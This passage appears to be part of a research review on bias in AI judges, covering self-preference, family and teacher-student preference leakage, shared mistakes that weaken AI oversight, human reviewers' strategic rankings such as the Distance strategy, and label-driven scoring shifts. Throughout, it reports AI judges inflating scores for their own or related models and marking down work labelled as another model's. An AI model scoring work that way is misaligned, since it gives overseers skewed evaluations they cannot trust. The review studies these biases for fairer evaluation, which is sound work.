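Scores need a different method from pairwise verdicts, because some judges are simply stricter than others. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers. Three trained human raters scored each answer too, on six qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The researchers then fitted this regression:

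judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j·(own answer) + λ_F·(relative's answer) + η_d + ε

S is the average human score for the same answer, and β_j is how closely judge j follows it. δ_j is the judge's general severity, and η_d allows for differences between the six qualities. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition is met and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the bonus a judge gives itself and λ_F is the bonus it gives other models of its family. α is a constant, and ε is random error.

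Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If human raters give the judge's own answer and another model's answer 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

Claude and GPT judges gave related models higher scores than the human ratings warranted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such family bias. Two older Claude models showed family bias but almost no self-bias, so a rule that only stops judges from grading themselves would miss cases like theirs.

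The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the self-bias. The main weakness is the use of human scores as the reference, because the raters' agreement was low after correction for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect). If they missed a real advantage of the Claude models, the regression would count it as family bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges in a model family excluded from the comparison, and also when they controlled for length.

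The null result for Llama fits reasonably well with Awuni and colleagues, who found their smallest lift for Llama. Other studies also suggest that family preference varies from judge to judge. Pombal and colleagues report that Gemma judges tend to overrate Gemma models on the medical conversations of HealthBench, whereas Llama judges show no strong preference for their family. The Gemma result is much narrower when judges are compared on the same candidate. After correction for general leniency, the smallest Gemma judge gave its two larger relatives 8.5 and 5.8 extra points out of 100, while every judge from outside the family gave each of them less than one. The two larger Gemma judges gave the smallest Gemma 3.1 and 4.4 extra points, but this was not unusual, since two Qwen judges gave it 4.1 and 4.9. GPT-5 overrated itself but underrated its relative gpt-oss-120b by 1.5 points.

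Two smaller checks also had mixed results. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges gave their smaller relatives win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges did, while a large Qwen judge gave its relatives win rates 2.8 points lower. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges and found no consistent advantage for either judge's own family. On one of the paper's two measures, each judge scored its own model 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

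A judge is therefore more likely to favor a model from its own developer, but it won't necessarily do so. As with self-preference, testing the particular judge is a better guide than a general suspicion of bias.

### Teachers and students

Many models are trained on text that another model wrote. If the model that wrote the text, or a relative of it, later judges the trained model, it may rate its own habits as good writing. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family.

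Their main experiment works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts.
2. Each set of answers trains a separate copy of the same base model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 14B. These copies are the students, and they differ only in their teacher.
3. The students answer the questions of two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.
4. Two teachers each judge the answers of their two students against each other.

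In one case, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred the GPT-4o student in only 36.8% of the same comparisons. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini preferred its own student in 63.2% of comparisons and GPT-4o preferred the Gemini student in 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average of 54.05%. The preference leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score roughly equals the gap between the judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here. Because the score combines both judges' preferences, it doesn't show which judge is biased.

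Li and colleagues then varied how the models were related, using GPT and Gemini models as teachers and judges and Mistral 7B as the student. The scores are averages over the two benchmarks.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data from a descendant of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data from a descendant of the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
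| Same family, same series (GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

In the descendant cases, a student of the judge generated the training data for a new student. The judge's preference was almost as strong for this candidate, even though it was two generations removed. A judge from the same family showed a much smaller preference, and one from an older series showed hardly any. The older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, may have shown less preference partly because they are weaker judges, and a judge that chooses more randomly shows smaller preferences of every kind.

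These results suggest that company names are a poor basis for recusal. A rule based on them would bar GPT-3.5 Turbo from judging a GPT-4o answer, where the relation between the models may matter little, but would let GPT-4o judge a Mistral model trained on 30,000 GPT-4o answers. A rule based on lineage would exclude GPT-4o in the second case, if the evaluator knew the lineage.

The score also depends on how the student learned. When the teacher only picked the better of two answers and the student trained on those choices, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When the student was only given four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7%. When Li and colleagues diluted the teacher's answers with other text, the score fell along with the teacher's share. They found no safe threshold, so a rule that treats a model as related to a judge if it used any of the judge's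 output could cover a great many models.

Not every pair of judges showed leakage. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. A score near zero means that the two judges agree about the two students, which could be because neither is biased or because both favour the same style. On 100 questions with human verdicts, Gemini favoured its own student the most and Llama favoured its own the least.

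Evidence from real leaderboards is limited. Three Vicuna models trained on GPT outputs ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. This comparison includes only three related models, so other differences between the leaderboards could explain the gap.

### Familiar text

One explanation covers a judge's preference for its own answers and for those of sibling and student models. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its own text is therefore predictable to it, and so is text from models with similar training. If judges score predictable text higher regardless of its quality, they will favor related models even when they can't identify which model wrote an answer.

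This account goes back to Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), whose *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* first circulated in 2024. They measured predictability by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. They compared the choices of six AI judges with those people had made between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena. Four of the six favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, these four treated their own answers much like anyone else's.

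The six judges were small, early models. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study, but Wataoka and colleagues could not test the explanation on it because they could not obtain its perplexities. They did find the same tendency in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

Awuni and colleagues extended the test to model families. For each answer, they recorded the average log-probability that the judge assigned to each token. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, which means the judge gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in the first group and 25% in the second. When the researchers added this measure to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the judge's family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In terms of odds, the family advantage shrank from about 35% to 12%.

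Awuni and colleagues reject the conclusion that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, for three reasons. In this kind of regression, coefficients can change when a new variable is added, even if that variable is not a link in the causal chain. Similar training could also make a relative's text more predictable and, separately, give both models the same standards for a good answer, in which case making the text less predictable would not remove the preference. And predictable text may sometimes be better. A causal test would have to vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

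Li and colleagues came closer to such a test. They had another model, Qwen 3 8B, rewrite the students' answers to remove one feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the original style was removed, 9.8% when the formatting was removed and 11.2% when the wording was removed. For the Llama and Gemini pair, it fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. So surface features account for a substantial part of the preference, at least for some judges. But the rewriting could also have changed the answers' quality, and much of the leakage remained each time.

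Some evidence also counts against the familiarity account. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlated less with perplexity than with answer length or a judge's ability to recognize its own text. But their judges checked answers against specific criteria, and familiar phrasing may influence such checks less than it influences an open choice between two answers.

Familiarity would be a convenient basis for recusal because an evaluator could measure it for each answer without knowing how the models are related. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording it as a warning sign. Measuring it requires the judge's token probabilities, which are available for downloadable models but often not for closed ones.

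### Similar models from different developers

If judges favor what resembles them, company names are only a rough guide to which models benefit. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models that can process images to caption 4,500 pictures and then score one another's captions. They adjusted the scores for each judge's scoring habits and then for each candidate's average, so a positive value means that a judge favored a candidate more than judges usually do.

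Four of the models build on Alibaba's Qwen language models, although they come from different developers. Nine of the 12 adjusted scores they gave one another were positive, the second-highest count for any group of four models in the study. Each candidate's adjusted scores average zero, so about half would be positive without any favoritism. The result suggests favoritism but does not prove it. LLaVA-1.5 favored two successors, one of which reuses its training data and the component that links images to text. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favored each other, although they have different developers and no publicly known relationship. Koyama and colleagues could not determine why because the training data is secret.

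Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance directly. Their measure, CAPA, is the rate at which two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, corrected for the agreement to expect from their accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and are independent, both will be right on 49% of questions and both will pick the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so κ also reflects cases where two models are nearly undecided between the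 same answers.

The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions twice, first as multiple choice and then without options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen 2.5 7B had answered only 41% correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B 51%.

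All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.60 and 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and between 0.35 and 0.45 for larger ones, but it remained statistically significant for every judge. These figures combine related and unrelated models, so they do not show how strong the effect is when the judge and the model come from different developers.

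A judge's preference for related models can come from shared mistakes rather than taste. Without an answer key, a judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, which helps any model with the same misconceptions, regardless of who built it. An answer key would remove much of this advantage, but replacing the judge helps only if the new one makes different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues point out that some leaderboards exclude only the judge itself from their rankings. A rule based on similarity would go further, but κ is a matter of degree, and there is no threshold in the data above which a judge is too similar to serve. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so any strict limit would become harder to meet over time. An evaluator who replaces a conflicted judge with the best model from another company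 may get one that makes many of the same mistakes.

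## How scientists review competitors' work

Replacing a related judge with a competitor's model helps only if judges don't mark down rivals. The worry about bias against rivals comes from human institutions, where the people best qualified to review a scientist's work often compete with that scientist for money, publication or credit.

A competitor may give a paper a low score because they stand to lose a prize if the author succeeds, or because they work in the same field and know more about the weaknesses of the author's approach. A personal tie between them could also raise or lower the score. These causes often occur together, so studies have to separate them to show that rivalry affects scores.

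### Sharing a prize

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, used a laboratory experiment to isolate the effect of rivalry for a prize. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and chose an exhibition to submit them to, much as a scientist chooses a journal. In each round, they also reviewed three other people's pictures, scoring each from 0 to 10. Reviewers and artists did not know each other's identities. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned their artists money.

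In the non-competitive condition, every displayed picture earned a fixed reward, while in the competitive condition, the artists whose pictures were displayed shared the reward. If an exhibition has $12 to share and displays three pictures, each artist gets $4. If one of them, as a reviewer, keeps another's picture out, the remaining two get $6 each. A reviewer in the competitive condition therefore has a reason to mark down pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own, but not pictures submitted elsewhere.

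Many reviewers did so deliberately, according to *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti's own account of the experiment in The Conversation. Reviewers also agreed with one another less under competition. To check the reviews, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings from 620 outsiders who had nothing to gain. Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, but the displayed pictures were no better on average because reviewers rejected more pictures overall, including more of the good ones. Without competition, reviewers accepted more weak pictures.

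Because the researchers controlled the payments, this is good evidence that a shared prize can cause unfair reviews. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens in science, because the participants had no professional reputation to protect and benefited immediately from keeping a rival out.

### Scores and rankings

The scoring system made unfair reviews easy. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, point out that when the outcome depends on average scores, a purely selfish reviewer does best by giving everyone the lowest mark. Reviewers don't score their own work, so their marks only affect how well their competitors do. Suppose my picture averages 6, and two other reviewers have given a rival's picture 8 and 5. If I honestly give it 8, it averages 7 and beats mine. If I give it 0, it averages 4.3 and loses. The strategy works however good my picture is, and I can use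 it without looking at the others.

A reviewer who must submit a ranking cannot put every work last, because moving one down moves another up. Stelmakh and colleagues studied a small example in which five people each submit one work and rank three of the others, and the organizer adds up the places. They assumed that all but one reviewer was honest and tried every fixed way the remaining reviewer could reorder the true ranking. No reordering beat honesty for every possible position of that reviewer's own work.

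To gain from a dishonest ranking, a reviewer has to consider which works are close in value to their own. Suppose the works have true values from 1 to 20, mine is worth 10, and I have to rank works worth 16, 12, 7 and 2. The honest order is 16, 12, 7, 2. A better order for me is 2, 16, 7, 12. The weakest work won't overtake mine even if I put it first, and the strongest will probably beat mine anyway, so I put the two works nearest to mine at the bottom. Stelmakh and colleagues call this the Distance strategy, and it helped the reviewer wherever their own work ranked when all the other reviewers were honest.

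### A test for strategic rankings

An honest ranking should not depend on what the reviewer has submitted. Stelmakh and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test:

1. For each reviewer, find the final place of their own work, given the ranking they submitted.
2. Subtract the place it would have taken on average if they had ranked the works at random.
3. Add up these differences over all reviewers. First place counts as 1, so a negative total means that the rankings helped their authors.
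4. Pretend that the reviewers wrote different works, chosen at random from those they did not review, and recalculate the total. Repeat this many times.
5. If the real total is lower than about 95% of the pretend totals, conclude that at least some reviewers took their own work into account.

If everyone is honest, the rankings should help the reviewers' real works no more than the pretend ones, and the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires that works be assigned to reviewers at random and that reviewers' honest opinions be unrelated to their own work. The second condition is hard to assume for scientists who use a method because they believe in it. It would be even harder to assume for an AI judge, since the same model writes the answers and forms the opinions.

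The test is more powerful if the organizer has impartial rankings, for example from a course instructor. The organizer can then check whether each reviewer's ranking would have helped that reviewer if everyone else had been honest.

To try out the test on people who were certainly manipulating their rankings, the researchers recruited 55 students from a graduate AI course and told them to improve their own position in a 20-player game. Each player had a value from 1 to 20 and ranked four others after seeing their values. The students played four rounds against honest bots and a fifth against one another. The researchers then repeatedly drew groups of 20 students and applied the test to each group.

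| Round | Opponents | Share using the Distance strategy | Detection rate with impartial rankings | Detection rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest bots | 37% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | Honest bots | 53% | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | Honest bots | 93% | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | Honest bots | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | Other students | 78% | 9% | 8% |

These results come from Stelmakh and colleagues. The strategy shares leave out students whose strategy was unclear. In the first round, half of the remaining students reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. The test detects only successful manipulation, so it did better once the students learned to manipulate well. Without impartial rankings, it measured success against the other students' distorted rankings and missed most of the manipulation. The researchers attribute the low detection rate in round five to an unlucky assignment of players.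 When they simulated the same strategies with 1,000 other assignments, the test with impartial rankings again detected manipulation more often than chance.

Organizers of a real review rarely have impartial rankings, so a negative result would be weak evidence of honesty. The test also covers all the reviewers together and cannot identify individual cheats, so it is unsuitable for deciding whom to recuse. It can help an organizer decide whether to adopt an "impartial" rule, under which a reviewer's ranking does not affect where their own work places. Such rules remove the reward for manipulation, but they use the reviews less efficiently and may reduce reviewers' effort.

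### Experts are harsher near their own field

Scientists also give lower scores to work close to their own when they aren't competing for the same prize. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals on hormone-related disease to each of 142 evaluators, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

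The researchers measured closeness by comparing the standard medical keywords a professional librarian assigned to each proposal with the keywords of the evaluator's own publications. To hold quality fixed, they compared different evaluators' scores for the same proposal, as Awuni and colleagues did for AI judges. They also adjusted for how strict each evaluator was overall. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest evaluators did. The standard error was 0.33, so the plausible range is about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

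Rivalry could explain this, because a successful proposal on a related topic may draw money and attention away from the evaluator's own research. Expertise could also explain it, because someone who knows a field well sees more of a proposal's merits and flaws, and if the merits are obvious to everyone, the extra knowledge mostly reveals flaws.

Boudreau and colleagues favor the second explanation. Scores fell steadily as closeness increased, without the sudden drop for the closest proposals that one would expect if evaluators were protecting their own interests. Evaluators were also no harder on proposals that were both close and highly original, which should have been the most threatening. The pattern held for nearly all evaluators and did not differ detectably by seniority or gender. The evaluators were also far more established than the applicants, with about ten times as many publications,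 so few can have been competing with them for the same jobs.

None of this rules out a mild rivalry that grows gradually with closeness and affects almost everyone. Failing to find differences between groups of evaluators is also weaker evidence than showing that they behaved alike. Nobody knows the proposals' true quality, so the experiment can't show that the harsher scores were more accurate. The experts' judgment does have some indirect support. When the researchers removed some of the noise from the closest evaluators' rankings, those rankings moved further from the less expert ones, but only among the best proposals. Expert knowledge should matter most there, because the differences in quality are subtle.

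The two explanations have opposite implications for recusal. If close evaluators give low scores to protect their own position in the field, a funder should exclude them. If they see real flaws, excluding them removes the best critics. Either way, a proposal assigned to close evaluators is at a disadvantage. Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting the scores for each evaluator's severity and distance from the proposal, which addresses that unfairness without excluding anyone.

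### Reviewers favor papers that cite them

A reviewer also benefits when a paper that cites them is published, because citations count in hiring and promotion. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reviewers favor papers that cite them, using 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers from two computer science conferences, the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). Reviewers at both conferences did not know who had written the papers.

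Comparing the scores of cited and uncited reviewers would be misleading. An uncited reviewer may give a lower score because the paper omits the reviewer's relevant work, which is a real flaw that other reviewers might not notice. Cited reviewers may also know the subject better, be more senior, or have asked to review the paper. Papers that cite none of their reviewers may be off topic for the conference. The researchers designed their analysis to account for these possibilities and used only the first reviews, written before any discussion.

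"Cite-seeing and Reviewing" found that citing a reviewer's work raised that reviewer's score by about 0.23 points on EC's five-point scale and by up to 0.42 points on ICML's six-point scale. An extra full point from one reviewer moves a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so the EC effect would move it up by roughly 2.5%, which matters mostly for papers near the acceptance cutoff. The researchers could not assign citations at random, so other differences between cited and uncited reviewers could contribute to the effect. The bias may also be unconscious.

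A cited reviewer often works on a topic close to the author's, so the same person may have one reason to be harsh and another to be kind. This may help explain why Boudreau and colleagues found that close evaluators gave lower scores, while an earlier study by Li of committees at the US National Institutes of Health found that proposals citing committee members were more likely to win funding. Personal ties can make even direct competitors lenient with each other. *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments* (Li, Louis and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model to show that people who review each other's work can inflate their ratings out of reciprocity, especially when they review in turn. An organizer who knows only that two scientists compete therefore can't predict whether one will review the other harshly or leniently.

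### When every reviewer is a competitor

Field evidence on reviewers who also submit work is harder to interpret. *An Examination of Sources of Peer-Review Bias* analyzed 7,383 sets of ratings for 1,983 posters submitted to three annual conferences of a professional society. Reviewers who had submitted posters gave lower average ratings than those who had not. Rivalry could explain this, but so could higher standards among active researchers. Posters with a reviewer among their authors also received higher ratings, which fits the idea that these reviewers were stronger researchers but could also reflect favoritism.

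The largest recent test of review by competitors is at the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio observatory in Chile. It receives about 1,600 proposals a year and can accept only a small share of them. Since 2021 it has used distributed peer review, in which each team that applies for telescope time must name a member to review other teams' proposals. The reviewer ranks ten proposals from best to worst without seeing the applicants' names, and the observatory rejects the team's own proposal if the reviews don't arrive. An algorithm assigns proposals by expertise, so reviewers mostly judge work fairly close to their own.

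Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared 80,814 of these reviews with those of the expert panels that ALMA used before. Any two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order about 56% to 57% of the time, almost exactly as often as panel members had before discussing the proposals. Chance would give 50%. The ranks for a typical proposal were only 1.5% more spread out than in simulations based on the panel members' scores. If rivalry had distorted many rankings, it should have lowered agreement among reviewers, as it did in the art game.

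This is reassuring, but the comparison was not designed to detect strategic ranking and could easily miss it. If one reviewer in ten had ranked proposals at random, an agreement rate of 56.5% would have dropped only to about 55.3%. The panels also included competitors, since some members had submitted proposals. And ALMA began hiding applicants' identities from reviewers when it introduced the new system, which could have offset some harm from rivalry.

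ALMA's reviewers also have much less to gain from ranking a rival unfairly than the artists in the laboratory did. Each reviewer sees fewer than 1% of the competing proposals and supplies one of the ten ranks that each proposal receives. Ranking the best proposal last instead of first worsens its average rank by only 0.9 places, and it moves nine other competitors up. Honest reviewing at ALMA therefore would not show that reviewers are honest when a single low score can eliminate a rival.

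*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments on working peer-review systems. It concludes that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewer is and what they know, and finds that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. Rivalry could most affect reviews of good submissions, but so could honest differences in expertise, and we can't tell which is responsible from disagreement alone.

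Competitor bias outside the laboratory is therefore plausible but weakly supported. Separating rivalry from expertise would require comparing the same reviewers with and without a competing submission, and no field study here does that. The experimental evidence justifies recusal when a reviewer benefits directly from a rival's failure and has enough influence to cause it, but not the assumption that everyone who works on the same problem will be unfair. It also gives little reason to expect rivalry from an AI judge that gains nothing when a competitor's model loses.

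## Whether AI judges mark down rivals

An AI judge could underrate a competitor's work even if it gains nothing by doing so. Its training data might have given it a low opinion of the competitor's model, or it might give lower scores to any work it knows isn't its own. Either bias would matter to an evaluator who replaces a conflicted judge, because the new one usually comes from a competing developer. But the usual measure of bias is the gap between a judge's score for its own work and other judges' scores for the same work. That gap can't show whether the judge overrates its own work or the others underrate it.

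### One gap, two explanations

Suppose models A and B each write an answer, and each scores both answers out of 10.

| | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from A | 8 | 7 |
| Score from B | 7 | 8 |

Scores from competing models alone can't show whether judges favor themselves or mark down rivals. Suppose two models judge each other's answers as well as their own, and each gives its own an 8 and its rival's a 7. Both answers might deserve a 7, with each judge adding a point to its own, or both might deserve an 8, with each judge taking a point off its rival's. Adding more competing models as judges doesn't help, because adding a point to one's own answer always produces the same scores as taking a point off everyone else's when the true values are one point higher.

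Human experts' scores can show whether AI judges favor themselves or mark down their rivals. Suppose two judges each give their own answer an 8 and the other's a 7. If experts give both answers a 7, the judges favored themselves, and if experts give both an 8, the judges marked each other down. This holds only if experts and judges use the scale the same way. If the judges score everything a point higher than the experts do, an expert's 7 is equivalent to a judge's 8, so the 7 each judge gave its rival was harsh even if the experts also gave both answers a 7.

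Comparing two scores from the same judge avoids this problem. The evaluator has judge A score model B's answer twice, once with no author named and once with B's name on it. A drop from 8 to 7 would mean that B's name lowered the score by one point. However, this comparison misses any bias that the text itself triggers, such as a bias against unfamiliar styles.

Many published figures have no such anchor. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three AI judges to look for manipulative behavior in chatbots' replies, including bias toward the developer's own brand. The Gemini judge rated the Gemini models as less deceptive on brand bias than the GPT and Claude judges did. Either the Gemini judge was lenient or the other two were harsh on Google's models, or both may be true. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* treats a judge as objective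 if it favors its own model family only as much as the other judges favor that family, which assumes that the other judges are fair to their competitors.

The problem is worst when every judge is also a candidate. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. Even with names hidden, most models scored their own answers higher than the other 11 did. The researchers caution that this gap has several causes, including differences in how strict the judges are. They exclude self-scores from the ranking, but point out that a model could still rise in it by marking down its competitors.

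The models showed no sign of marking down rivals on a large scale. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models' scores for one another correlated at 0.90 with the share of questions each model got right. Their scores for themselves correlated at only 0.54. If the judges had marked down their strongest competitors in particular, the first correlation should have been much weaker. But an equal penalty for every rival would leave it unchanged, and a correlation across 12 models is too coarse to reveal a penalty for one close competitor.

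### "Another language model"

Chae and colleagues had ten judges score the same work with the label "your own selection", with the label "another language model", and with no label as a baseline.

Each of the ten models chose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. The models wrote nothing, so the judges had no writing style to recognize. Every judge first scored all 300 selections without labels, from 1 to 7 on four qualities such as originality and coherence. The researchers then formed 40 pairs for each judge, matching one of its own selections with one of another model's that it had scored almost equally. The judge scored every selection in these pairs twice, once labeled as its own and once as the other model's, so half of the labels were false.

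On average, the same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model". Its actual source changed the score by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.02 figure is less informative than it looks, because the researchers deliberately paired selections that the judge already scored alike.

The round without labels is better evidence that real authorship made no difference. Two judges gave almost everything the same few scores. The other eight scored their own selections just 0.003 points higher than other models' selections (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06), after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. Unless two opposite biases cancelled out, these judges on average neither favored themselves nor penalized rivals when they didn't know which model had made each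 selection.

With labels, the judges behaved quite differently from one another. The table shows how far each judge's average score moved from its unlabeled baseline.

| Judge | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's | Difference between the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.131 | −0.523 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.175 | −0.444 | 0.619 |
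| Kimi K2.6 | +0.147 | −0.386 | 0.533 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.081 | −0.265 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 | 0.342 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 | 0.321 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 | 0.298 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 | 0.192 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same figure in the last column, but their scores changed from the baseline in different ways. Claude raised its scores for work labeled as its own by 0.275 points and scored work labeled as another model's about as it had without a label. GPT-5.5 did not change its scores for work labeled as its own but lowered those for work labeled as the other model's by 0.340. Six judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Averaged over all ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label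 lowered them by 0.28, so about two-thirds of the label effect came from marking down work attributed to another model.

The difference between the labels is more certain than how much of it comes from favor and how much from penalty, because any mention of an author may shift a judge's scores. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels. It was also one of the two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

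Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, which are closer to the work that AI judges usually see. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and a smaller Claude model rewrote them in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the judges scored the same proposal 0.20 points higher overall when it was labeled as their own, with novelty 0.24 points higher but feasibility 0.12 points lower. Real authorship again made no measurable difference. Self-promotion wouldn't explain the lower feasibility scores, so the label may instead change what the judge expects of the work. The proposal figures are differences between the two labels, so they can't show how much of the effect was a penalty.

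The label in the main experiment named no model, so the penalty can't come from any particular model's bad reputation. It may not come from rivalry either. The prompt didn't mention a competition, and judges told that the work came from "another language model" may have been reacting to the fact that a machine did it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models rated how far they agreed with identical texts under different labels. Some agreed less with a text when it was labeled as a language model's. To find out how much of the penalty is specific to other models, researchers would need to add a label such as "a human author" to the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

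### Well-known names

Real evaluations that reveal authorship usually name the model, and models have reputations. According to *BiasScope* (2026), one known bias of AI judges is that they assess identical content differently when it carries a famous model's name rather than an anonymous identifier.

A judge can give a competitor a lower score because of rivalry or because of the competitor's reputation. If judges mark down rivals, the effect of seeing a model's name should depend on which model is judging, and a model should not mark down its own name. If judges defer to reputation, the name should shift every judge's scores in the same direction, including those of the model it belongs to.

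*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can distinguish the two. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then chose the best post for every title and rated all 30 posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models judged the posts four times, once with no model names, once with the true names and twice with different sets of swapped names.

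When the posts had no names on them, each judge chose its own post between 45% and 50% of the time. With the true names shown, Gemini's votes for its own posts fell from 45.3% to 11.3%. When the same posts carried Claude's name, Gemini chose them 51.4% of the time. Rivalry can't explain why a judge would vote less often for posts under its own name.

Little of Claude's apparent self-preference was peculiar to Claude. It chose its own posts 13 percentage points more often when it could see its name on them, but ChatGPT also chose Claude's posts 11 points more often when it saw the name, a difference of about two points. In one test with swapped labels, Claude chose its own post 54% of the time even though that post was labeled ChatGPT and another was labeled Claude.

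Other models' posts did worse when they were labeled as Gemini's. Claude's votes for its own posts fell from 46.7% without names to 18.5% when the posts carried Gemini's name, and ChatGPT's votes for its own posts fell by 24 percentage points under the same label. The detailed ratings changed less, by at most 12 points out of 100.

These numbers come from only ten titles. Each vote picks one post out of three, so a gain for Claude is a loss for another model, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether Claude's name attracted the judges or Gemini's put them off. But the judges largely agreed about whose name made a post better, which reputation explains much better than rivalry does.

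Betley and colleagues gave AI judges four answers to each question, all written by the same Claude model but randomly labeled as the work of Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. A fair judge would pick each label 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, working as coding agents, both favored the labels of the more capable models. Each also showed some preference for its own company's labels, though GPT-5.4 did so on everyday requests but not on mathematical proofs.

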